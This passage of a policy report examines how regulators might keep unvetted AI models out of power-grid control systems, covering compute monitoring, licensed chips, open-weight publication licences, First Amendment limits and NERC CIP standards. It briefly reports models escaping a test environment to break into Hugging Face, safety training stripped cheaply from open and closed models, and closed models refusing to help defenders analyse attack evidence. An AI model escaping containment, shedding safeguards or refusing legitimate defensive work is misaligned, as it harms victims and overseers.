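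Identity checks suit the training of large models, where there are few customers and jobs last for weeks. They are less suited to the use of finished models, where people send vast numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. A regulator may also learn very little from the customer's name. If the engineer had rented a machine, the check would have shown only that the customer was a respectable power company, which would not have raised concern. If a supplier's monitoring product sent data to the supplier's own cloud account, the records would list the supplier and perhaps not the utility.

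An identity check hinders intruders, who must then obtain a false identity, a stolen account or someone else's computer. The exposed Ollama machines give them the last of these for free. SentinelLABS warns that the owner pays for the electricity while the attacker receives the output. The check doesn't apply to the substation, because the utility owns the server and has no cloud account for it.

### Watching what the machines do

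A cloud company could also monitor its customers' work, but how much it can observe depends on the service it sells. A company that hosts a model can count tokens, read requests and block harmful instructions. One that rents out a bare machine can measure processor use, power and network traffic. From those measurements it could probably recognise the training of a large model, which keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. A model that explains a few alarms each night would be harder to recognise, because it produces short bursts of work, as much other software does.

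Ansari describes a finer method for models that contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. By logging which experts were active, a provider might be able to tell whether a model was mostly writing code or looking up facts. None of the providers in the study offers this, and Ansari expects it would take two or three years to build. Measuring the energy each request uses is further off. Neither method would identify the equipment the model was being used on, so writing a script for a circuit breaker could look much the same as writing one for a website.

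Reading the requests would be more informative, but it would also cause the greatest loss of privacy. A utility's requests might include network diagrams, fault records and the names of staff on duty, so stored logs of them would be very useful to anyone planning an attack. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its logs for 90. Approved OpenAI customers can have their content left out of the logs or arrange for OpenAI to retain nothing. Customers with the most sensitive work have good reason to choose the shortest retention available, which leaves the provider with the least to inspect where a mistake would do the most harm. Ansari adds that the law on this kind of monitoring lags behind the technology.

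None of this touches the substation server, because no outside provider handles its requests.

### Twenty controls on a running model

Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Ansari objects to measuring only the computation used in training. Ansari adds that agent software can make a modest model powerful and that compression can let highly capable models run on ordinary hardware. The paper, published in September 2026, therefore lists 20 controls that could apply while a model is running.

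| Purpose | Controls | Examples | Basis already in commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | Counting tokens; linking requests to an account | 4 |
| Verification | 7 | Signing a record of an agent's actions; reporting test results | 4 |
| Enforcement | 7 | Limiting an agent's tools; suspending a deployment | 7 |

The rating that 15 of the 20 controls received means only that a large provider already sells the underlying technology. A regulator might still be unable to rely on it. Ansari also assessed each control against different opponents and found none adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Retraining could remove any safeguards inside the model. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second person rated seven of the controls and agreed exactly with Ansari on five.

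The bigger difficulty for infrastructure is that the ratings cover commercial hosting, and Ansari treats local machines as a gap in coverage. Whoever provides the model as a service holds nearly all the controls, and when a utility runs the weights itself, the utility is that provider. It can meter its own model, limit the model's tools and install an off switch. These are sensible measures that might prevent an accident, but the regulator would still learn only what the utility chose to report.

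Attestation, one of the verification controls, could help an inspector who is already on site. A protected part of the computer measures the software and model that the computer has loaded, then signs the result with a key that the owner cannot extract. The inspector compares the signed result with the approved version, without needing a copy of the weights. Google Cloud and Nvidia offer the underlying technology, but the main providers had not built it into their model services when Ansari surveyed them in May 2026.

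Attestation would give an honest utility a convenient way to prove that a supplier had not secretly swapped the model. It would not expose a dishonest or forgetful utility, because a valid signature from one server doesn't rule out another server in the same cabinet running an unreported model.

### A chip that needs a licence

A control built into the chip would travel with it, even into a substation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, designed one along these lines:

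1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a small second processor.
2. Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through the second processor, which can check the work against a set of rules.
3. The rules might require a current licence for certain computations, for example those above a given size.
4. The second processor needs a software update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If no update arrives, it stops the AI chip.
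5. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could set the rules. Under those rules, the design could also report a chip's approximate location or stop the chip from working outside an approved area. This comes closer than any other compute check to showing where models are running, but an approximate location near a city wouldn't show whether the chip is in a university or a substation.

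Petrie and colleagues' April 2025 proposal was a design, not a product. They were confident that some version was feasible, but several technical problems remained, and they expected early versions to compromise on security.

The proposal is also meant for much larger computers than the one in the substation. It lists as a limitation that the mechanism could govern only the most advanced AI, and for small-scale users it suggests little more than a cap on how many chips can work together. A single chip running a 70-billion-parameter model would be well within any such cap. A government could set the threshold low enough to include that chip, but it would then also be licensing thousands of universities, hospitals and game studios.

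An expiring licence also gives infrastructure a new way to fail. Utilities often keep substation computers off the internet for security, so somebody would have to carry each licence update to the site. If an update came late, the chip would stop, even if the control room depended on the approved model it was running. A utility might reasonably want an exemption for such sites, but these are the sites the regulator cares about.

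The design compares well with logging requests on privacy. The second processor could confirm a narrow statement, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the model or the data. Owners might object more to the off switch, because a company in one country would be buying equipment that officials in another might be able to disable.

Nobody can add the enclosure to chips already in use. Those chips will work for years and can run models released later. If small models keep catching up with the leading ones, the owner of a graphics card bought in 2026 will be able to do more with it in 2027 just by downloading a new file. Very large models are a little easier to control because they need so much memory. At 4 bits, the weights alone of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 18 chips of 80 GB each, so anyone who wants to run its successors will probably keep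 buying hardware. Licensed chips would therefore affect the biggest models first and the substation server last. Until they reach it, a regulator is most likely to find that server through an inspector who opens the cabinet or an entry in the utility's own software inventory.

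## Would a licence to publish model weights keep unvetted models out?

Inspecting cabinets one by one is slow, and a government could avoid much of that work by keeping dangerous models from being published for download. For an open-weight developer, the approval that the MONITOR Act would require amounts to a licence to publish. To keep an unreviewed model out of the substation, the licence would have to stop the developer from publishing the file where the engineer could find it.

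### The last chance to stop a developer

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer fix a dangerous fault in every copy or cut off a user who misuses one. Supporters of controls on publication conclude that pressure on the developer must come before publication to have much effect.

The refusals that developers train into their models are also easy to remove. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese firm also known as Z.ai, could build complete software exploits on its own. The company rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release, according to a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that stripping the Zhipu model's safeguards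 cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model only to the extent that they had shown it to be safe. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and a developer might present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. At present each company decides for itself, so one can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar. In 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model over safety concerns, but its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

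Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that closed models share the weakness. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. The objection is fair, but OpenAI could inspect the training examples that customers sent and withdraw the service, and nobody can do either for a model on a private server.

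### The case for open weights

A utility has practical reasons to want downloadable weights. It can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, so network diagrams and fault records stay on site. It can test one version and keep using it for years, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted model. Outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission.

Independence matters even more in countries with little computing capacity of their own. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found large public cloud sites in only 39 countries, and AI chips available to rent in only 30 of those countries. Organisations elsewhere must send their data abroad or run a downloaded model on whatever hardware they have.

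American companies joined the defence of open models in July 2026. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders tools like those attackers already have. They also asked for shared methods of evaluating models and more computing power for researchers.

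The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day, and by July 28 there were 77 signatories. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. Many of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Meta publishes its own. Microsoft's signature is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because the company also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. The two positions are compatible if Microsoft does not consider such testing premature.

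An incident that same week supported the argument about defenders. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack, because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. An electricity company under attack could face the same problem, and it would have little time to persuade a provider that it was the victim.

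Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that his company had never sought a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders. He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale. One incident is not enough to show whether he is right about defenders. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw among the many that a power company has to find and fix, often on equipment it can rarely switch off.

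In 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton suggested judging such claims by how much danger an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They found limited evidence of added danger and preferred downstream controls to a blanket restriction. The evidence about hacking has changed since then, as the tests of Zhipu's model show. A licensing agency should still ask how much danger a model adds, because refusing to license it adds little protection if an equally capable one is already free to download.

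### Why the licence stops at the border

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is an example of the problem. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model on July 16 but did not yet publish its weights. On July 22 a White House official accused Moonshot of training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable, an allegation Moonshot had denied the day before. The Treasury Secretary warned that Chinese firms that stole intellectual property in this way could face sanctions. Five days later Moonshot published the weights, in files totalling about 1.56 terabytes.

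An American licensing law could forbid the same publication, but Moonshot could upload the weights in China without an American regulator's approval. The American government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove its copy, but sites abroad could still offer the weights, and nobody could erase the copies people had already saved.

Existing trade restrictions have the same limit. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, but it kept publishing models. ComplexDiscovery explains that a listing mainly affects what Americans send to a company, while sanctions could restrict their transactions with it. Neither tool clearly covers an American who downloads a free file and never deals with the developer again.

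A strict American licence would therefore mainly affect American developers, whose open models already trail the best Chinese ones. Even if every American open model became unavailable, an engineer at a substation could still download the most capable open model.

China could change this by restricting publication too. The House report mentions accounts that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If both governments restrained their developers, a licence could delay the spread of new capabilities for much longer, although older models would still circulate.

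### Do restrictions drive users somewhere worse?

Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access can reduce safety by moving risky activity to places where nobody can monitor it. He expects people who lose access to a model to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules. The government then knows less about what they are running, and they may be no safer. He accepts that this depends on the alternatives, and that more users will stay where someone can audit them if a government offers monitored, affordable computing as it restricts open models.

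His historical cases support parts of this argument, though none of them tests all of it.

- **Chip smuggling.** In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had shut down a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that buyers will evade export controls. It does not reveal how many chips the controls kept from other buyers, and investigators could trace these chips because they were physical goods.
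- **Prohibited tools at work.** In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. This shows that workplace bans leak. Without a figure for similar organisations that had no ban, it cannot show that banning the tools increased hidden use.
- **DeepSeek R1.** In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model despite American limits on chip exports. The release is good evidence that one country's controls cannot prevent publication in another. But it says little about displaced users, since DeepSeek published its model in full view.
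- **Encryption in the 1990s.** The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and failed, largely because people could copy the code. Gomes contrasts this with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among governments that has worked reasonably well for traceable goods.

The encryption case is the closest match, but one academic could write a strong encryption program, while only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. A government can stop those companies from publishing, which it could not do with every cryptographer. After the first copy of a model gets out, the two cases are very similar.

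The cases show that restrictions don't stop everything, but not that they backfire. Even Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. In infrastructure, displacement would most plausibly happen when a licensing delay holds up an American model that comes with a detailed safety report, and a utility's engineer downloads a poorly documented foreign model instead. The utility would be worse off, even though the licensing agency had done its job.

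### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

American companies already use Chinese models in large numbers, even though no American ban has pushed them to. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Part of the investigation examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

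The chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were popular because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading systems. According to their report, as described in Bot Mutiny, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. They also found that Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handled about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and related costs.

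The most relevant case for a power company is that of Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. Anysphere chose the underlying model, not the utility, so a utility's programmer could have used Cursor to write control-room software without knowing that Composer 2 was based on a Chinese model.

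The chairmen compare the trend with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is reasonable on hidden dependence but weaker on how hard it is to switch. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A power company would probably need longer, because it would have to test the replacement against its equipment.

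The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Bot Mutiny, the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow procedure for waivers.

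### A ban on connecting is a different rule

The chairmen's infrastructure proposal would restrict what an operator may connect, but Moonshot could still publish and Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer service. The federal government has already taken this approach with its own computers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). That order does not cover private electricity companies.

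| Situation | No publication without a licence | No connection without approval |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer has a new open model | Can stop or delay publication | Leaves publication alone, but the utility needs approval to connect it |
| A foreign developer publishes a model abroad | Does little to stop the download | The utility still needs approval |
| An engineer saved a copy last year | Comes too late | Applies to the copy, if somebody knows about it |
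| A supplier has built a renamed model into a product | Helps only if it stopped the original model | Applies to the product, but the utility may not know what is inside |
| An intruder runs a private copy | May delay access to the newest American models | Does nothing |

A connection rule covers more of the cases in which an operator or supplier brings in an unvetted model, but only a publication licence might hinder an intruder. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A Korean rule about what banks may connect would not have applied to the attackers' computers, and DeepSeek would not have needed an American licence to publish its model.

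The chairmen's proposal also sorts models by nationality, which is a poor substitute for vetting because it would admit an untested American model and reject a Chinese one even after careful review. A model's origin can still be a reason for concern. Independent researchers cited in the report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, and an ordinary acceptance test might never include such a request. But a rule based on origin would have to specify whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese, and a utility couldn't apply the rule without knowing what each model was built on.

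Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. If he is right, the government would need to make such a rule compulsory and check that operators obey it.

### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a publication licence would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might treat such a licence. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so their conclusions are predictions based on lower-court rulings and related cases.

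Mark and Scher begin with *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program, Snuffle, as an academic project, and export rules required him to get a licence before sharing it abroad. The courts sided with him because he used the code to communicate ideas to other researchers. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as not extending this protection to object code, the version of a program that gives instructions to a machine. The decision does not bind courts today.

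Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, because nobody reads billions of weights one at a time and they exist to make a computer produce an output. People write, read and discuss training algorithms, however, so the First Amendment probably protects those. It probably also protects text that a person creates with a model, as that person's own speech.

Their critics answer that nobody can separate what a language model does from what it expresses, since its function is to produce language. The comparison with object code is also open to doubt on practical grounds, because researchers study published weights to learn how models work and to trace one model's descent from another. Weights therefore carry information between people, even if nobody reads them as text. A court could accept this and still allow some regulation, because judges have often upheld rules about what software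 does without denying that code can be expressive.

A ban on downloading foreign models could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects listeners as well as speakers. The Supreme Court has applied it even to foreign propaganda that Americans wanted to receive. If a court treated weights as speech, an American company could argue that it had a right to receive them from Moonshot.

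### Could an approval rule survive in court?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, whereas most speech laws punish it afterwards. Courts are very suspicious of such direct bans. In 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but failed to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

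In 1979, a federal judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. An order against publishing weights could end the same way if the file appeared on a foreign website before the case was decided.

Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme has a better chance, because courts treat it as an administrative restraint and allow it under certain conditions. If the scheme restricts protected speech, it normally needs:

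1. clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
2. prompt decisions;
3. a way to challenge a refusal in court;
4. a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

A court would also ask whether the rule targets the content of a model's output. If it does, the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is a hard test to pass. A rule that targets something else, such as a model's ability to break into computers, needs only a substantial connection to an important government interest. Mark and Scher expect approval rules to contain some of each, and think the government has some chance of passing even the harder test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.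 Lower courts have also upheld restrictions on software that gives trading advice and software for making untraceable guns.

On the opposing view, an examiner who fails a language model for its answers may be judging speech, since the model's output is mostly text. Training a model to pass could also change what it says on unrelated subjects, because developers understand the side effects of training poorly. A court may also find the predicted disaster too speculative. Mark and Scher accept that some judges could regard a loss of control over AI as too abstract, but expect the risk of AI helping with biological weapons to be easier to argue in court. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but they advise lawmakers to be cautious, assuming that courts will give models strong protection and getting clear authority from Congress.

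Some current proposals would have trouble meeting the four conditions. The June executive order uses a secret threshold, which could hardly serve as a clear standard if Congress made that review compulsory. Mark and Scher's own approval scheme requires companies to prove that their models are safe. A regulator that refused a licence merely because this proof was incomplete might be wrongly placing the burden of proof on the company. Mark and Scher's legal case is therefore strongest for a narrow rule with published tests, and much weaker for a general requirement to get permission before releasing any capable model.

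A connection rule, such as a law against letting an unapproved AI system operate a circuit breaker, largely avoids the dispute because it regulates electrical equipment. The utility can still download the model, study it and publish whatever it likes about it.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open publication?

Under the SAFE AI Act's discussion draft, a developer could still publish the weights of a model that met the government's standards, so the draft's federal tests and blocking powers would not by themselves end open publication.

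The standards could still have that effect for the most capable models. A model that reliably refuses to help hackers might pass if evaluators test it as its developer ships it, but could fail if they first spend a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards, as an attacker would. The second test is more realistic for open weights, but no amount of refusal training would get a model with strong hacking skills through it. The developer would have to remove those skills or keep the weights private.

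The draft's liability rule for a model's unintended actions could discourage developers from publishing weights even when the model passes. A company that has published its weights cannot watch for such actions and step in, as it could if it hosted the model itself. The effect would depend largely on whether the developer remained liable after someone else had retrained the model and given it new tools. A requirement for human oversight raises a similar problem, because the developer cannot control who supervises a downloaded copy.

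The fear that the draft would end open publication is therefore reasonable for the strongest American models and exaggerated for open models in general. A model small enough for the substation server would probably not count as frontier AI, so its developer could keep publishing it and the engineer could keep downloading it.

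## What stops an operator connecting an unapproved model to the power grid?

A downloaded model cannot affect a power grid until it has a network route to the equipment and an account that the control system accepts. On the larger parts of the North American grid, mandatory security standards called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards govern both. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States.

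As of late 2026, none of the standards mentions AI. They specify the results an operator must achieve and let it choose the technology, as FERC (2026) explains, so a language model is subject to the same rules as any other program. This avoids arguments about what counts as AI, but it also means no rule requires a check of whether the model can read a switching diagram.

### From an office computer to a circuit breaker

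Suppose an engineer at a large transmission company wants a downloaded model to read grid data and, if that goes well, to open and close circuit breakers. CIP-002 requires the company to sort its control systems into high, medium and low impact, so that security requirements match the harm that a system's loss or misuse could do to the grid (FERC, 2026). The engineer works in the main control centre, where the systems are high impact.

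An engineer could most easily start by running the unapproved model on an office computer with a copy of last week's measurements. Few CIP duties apply there because the computer has no route to the controls. The engineer would still need authorisation to give the model sensitive information about the control systems, such as detailed network diagrams.

Network separation is the barrier to a live feed, which requires a connection to the control network. Under CIP-005, the company must put the systems on that network inside an "electronic security perimeter", pass outside traffic through identified access points, and block any traffic that has no documented reason. The company would need one approved firewall rule to send data out to the model and another to let commands back in. Staff who log in from outside must go through an intermediate computer and give more than one proof of identity.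 This login rule covers remote access initiated by a person and excludes automatic traffic between systems, so it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent that logs in by itself.

The engineer could avoid the firewall by installing the model on a server inside the perimeter. CIP-010 requires the company to keep a baseline for each system, a record of its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change to the baseline. For high-impact systems, it must also test changes in advance and look for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days. The baseline works as an approved-software list, although the standard does not require computers to block everything else. If the engineer ran Ollama, a program for running models locally, its usual network port would show up as an unexplained change to the baseline. CIP-007 also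 requires the company to disable unnecessary ports, guard against malicious code and change default passwords.

CIP-010 also requires the company to verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. A matching hash would prove that the engineer had the file the developer published, but not that the model makes sound decisions.

Change records can also miss updates to a model that a supplier controls. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, says the supplier can update the model and alter a tool's behaviour without changing anything in the baseline. A company could close this gap by recording the model's version and hash alongside the software, and by reviewing the tool's access again whenever either changed.

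To issue commands, the model needs an account with the right permissions. CIP-004 governs who gets access, and its requirements for training and background checks were written for people. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises an October 2026 report in which FERC staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks under the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. Auditors can therefore find AI tools without a special AI rule. But FERC audited only several companies, so the finding does not show how many unapproved tools the auditors missed.

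If the model is part of a purchased product, CIP-013 requires the company to have a plan for managing supplier risks. The plan must cover topics including security incidents, known flaws, the integrity of updates and the supplier's remote access. The standard does not require the company to renegotiate existing contracts, so a supplier with an old contract could add a model in an update without having agreed to disclose it. The company would then have to find the change in its own records.

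The last barrier is physical. A protection relay measures current and voltage, and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. Another type of relay can stop a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step. These devices would prevent some of the worst results of a bad command, but they normally don't stop a breaker from opening on a healthy line. In December 2015, attackers took over the control software of Ukrainian distribution companies and used it to open breakers. The breakers opened because the commands came through the usual system, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

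An engineer acting alone would therefore have to get past several colleagues and would probably leave traces. But a company that wanted the model connected could authorise every step itself, without outside review beforehand.

### Audits and penalties

NERC and six regional bodies enforce the standards, and FERC can also enforce them independently. About 1,673 organisations in the United States must comply, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). They generally keep their own evidence of compliance, which auditors check periodically. An unapproved model could therefore run for some time between audits, and an auditor who relied on the organisation's list of systems might not find a server missing from it.

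The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, though actual penalties are usually far smaller. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement covering 127 violations by one company, then a record. RTO Insider's *Standards/Programs* mentions more typical penalties, a combined $246,000 that two regional bodies charged two utilities for breaking reliability standards. A large utility could easily afford that, but the audit, the repairs and the prospect of a much larger fine give its managers further reasons to comply.

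FERC's 2025 audits found weaknesses in some of the barriers an engineer would meet when connecting an unapproved model. According to GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs*, utilities need to review firewall rules regularly and monitor configuration changes consistently. Written policies were not enough if staff applied them inconsistently.

A newer standard, CIP-015, may help to find a hidden server. It requires operators to monitor traffic inside the perimeter, where a model could exchange data with control systems without passing through the firewall. FERC approved the standard's second version on August 10, 2026, and the requirements take effect in phases, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

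### Most grid computers have weaker protection

The control centre is the hardest place to connect an unapproved model. The engineer would meet fewer obstacles at a smaller site.

| Category | Example | What the engineer would meet |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Main control centre of a large transmission company | All the barriers above |
| Medium impact | A control system that could shut down 1,500 megawatts at one power plant | Most of the same barriers, but no compulsory advance testing or 35-day search for changes |
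| Low impact | A 100-megawatt solar farm on a high-voltage line | Basic limits on physical and network access, and a plan for security incidents |
| Outside the CIP standards | A 30-megawatt solar farm, or most local distribution equipment | The company's own rules, and any state or local requirements |

Most of the grid's control systems are classed as low impact. A company must identify the sites that contain them but need not list each system, so an auditor may have no inventory to check for a model. In its January roadmap for the standards, NERC (2026) reports that the stricter rules cover a smaller share of grid equipment than they did a decade ago, and that the share is still shrinking. New solar, wind and battery sites are a large part of the reason. Nearly all new generation may have remote access, sometimes through outside companies that are not registered with NERC.

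A company that controls plants remotely can be more important than any one site. According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC's 2026 audits found suppliers and affiliated companies controlling several power producers' equipment from one place. Together the plants met the medium-impact threshold, but each producer had rated its own systems low impact. If such a supplier connected an AI agent to its central controls, the agent could reach many plants at once, despite their low-impact ratings.

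In March 2026, FERC approved stronger rules for low-impact systems, which require operators to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. One commenter, Tammer Haddad, objected that detecting an intruder is of little use without a duty to respond. FERC declined to add a specific response requirement, partly because operators must already have incident plans. FERC estimated that the rules would cost a small company about $34,000, which is too little for cost alone to explain why they go no further.

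The new rules still won't require these sites to keep a software baseline. NERC recommends studying whether to extend basic measures, such as inventories and configuration records, to more systems. It also recommends developing a requirement for multi-factor authentication when staff log in to low-impact systems remotely. These changes would make an unapproved model harder to connect or easier to find, although neither is specific to AI.

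NERC's industry survey for the roadmap included AI among its 34 risks. The example was an attacker who corrupts the training data of an automatic voltage system and makes the grid unstable. An employee connecting an unreviewed model is a different problem, and the roadmap recommends no AI standard for either. NERC can revise its standards for a new technology when it chooses to. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards, largely to accommodate virtual machines, which let one computer act as several.

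### Human control and safe failure

The CIP standards focus on who and what may enter a control system. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners also covers what an AI system should be allowed to do once it is inside. Both this guidance and NIST's planned profile for infrastructure operators are voluntary.

The guidance separates AI that gives advice from AI that acts. Staff can put an advisory system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with a system that acts directly on equipment, because a problem can grow before staff notice it. They recommend limiting active control without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. If AI is changing the control logic, they recommend that operators add safety limits, readings from other sensors or points at which a person must intervene.

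In the engineer's case, a person might check each breaker command against a separate calculation of the power flows before confirming it. CISA also recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of normal users and machines, so that investigators can tell whether the model or a person gave a command.

The agencies expect AI systems to fail and want operators to plan for it. An operator should set thresholds for performance and safety, and return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. It should also know how to bypass or replace the AI without disrupting the plant. If the AI in the breaker system gives a late or contradictory answer, for example, the plan could be to leave every breaker in its current position and return switching to the control room.

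Manual control is a safeguard only if staff can still operate the plant themselves. Heavy reliance on AI can erode their skills, so the guidance calls for training that maintains those skills and teaches staff to check AI output against other instruments. It also recommends testing the AI on separate equipment before it is used in a working plant, first with simple simulations and later with real hardware.

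These are sensible rules for a careful operator, and they would probably prevent more accidents than a general certificate for the model. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly concern office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards used in industrial plants. For now, operators who follow the guidance have to decide for themselves how reliable a model needs to be.

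### What attackers found at water utilities

Water systems offer some evidence of what happens when connection checks aren't compulsory. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of public water systems. Three states and water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

The following month, hackers broke into an industrial controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water kept flowing. US agencies linked the attackers to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and eventually counted at least 75 compromised devices, at least 34 of them in the American water sector. In Ireland, an attack on a similar device left part of County Mayo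 without water for two days.

The attackers looked for controllers that were open to the internet and had a default password or none, which did not require AI. On the grid, CIP-007 requires operators to change known default passwords on medium- and high-impact systems where the equipment allows it, and CIP-005 would normally require such a controller to be behind a firewall. The two rules would probably have stopped this method. But many of the victims were small organisations, and an electricity company of similar size might fall outside both rules. Unitronics later updated its software to make users set a password, which helped customers who installed the update, whether or not a regulator inspected them.

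In 2024 the company Censys found about 145,000 industrial control services open to the internet worldwide, including more than 48,000 in the United States. These figures include building controls such as heating systems, so they don't show how many services could disrupt a utility.

In October 2024 Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities exposed on the internet, including 40 that anyone could operate without a password. Censys told the EPA and the software's maker, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% of the screens were still exposed. Owners fixed most of the screens once they knew about the problem, without a licensing scheme.

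### Do these barriers stop attackers who use AI?

The intruders in the Taiwan and Siemens cases would have ignored any approval rule, but they needed a route into the network and an account or flaw to exploit. Network separation and strong logins can therefore hinder attackers like them.

An attack on Poland's energy sector shows why those basic measures matter. On December 29, 2025, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million people. According to CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, the farms had internet-facing security devices that did not require a second proof of identity, and some of their controllers had default passwords. The hackers damaged equipment and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. Investigators suspected that a language model had written part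 of one of the hackers' file-wiping scripts.

The unprotected logins mattered much more than the script's origin, because requiring a second proof of identity might have kept the attackers out whether or not they used AI. These cases cannot show how well the barriers work overall, because companies rarely disclose failed attacks.

### What certification has done for solar inverters

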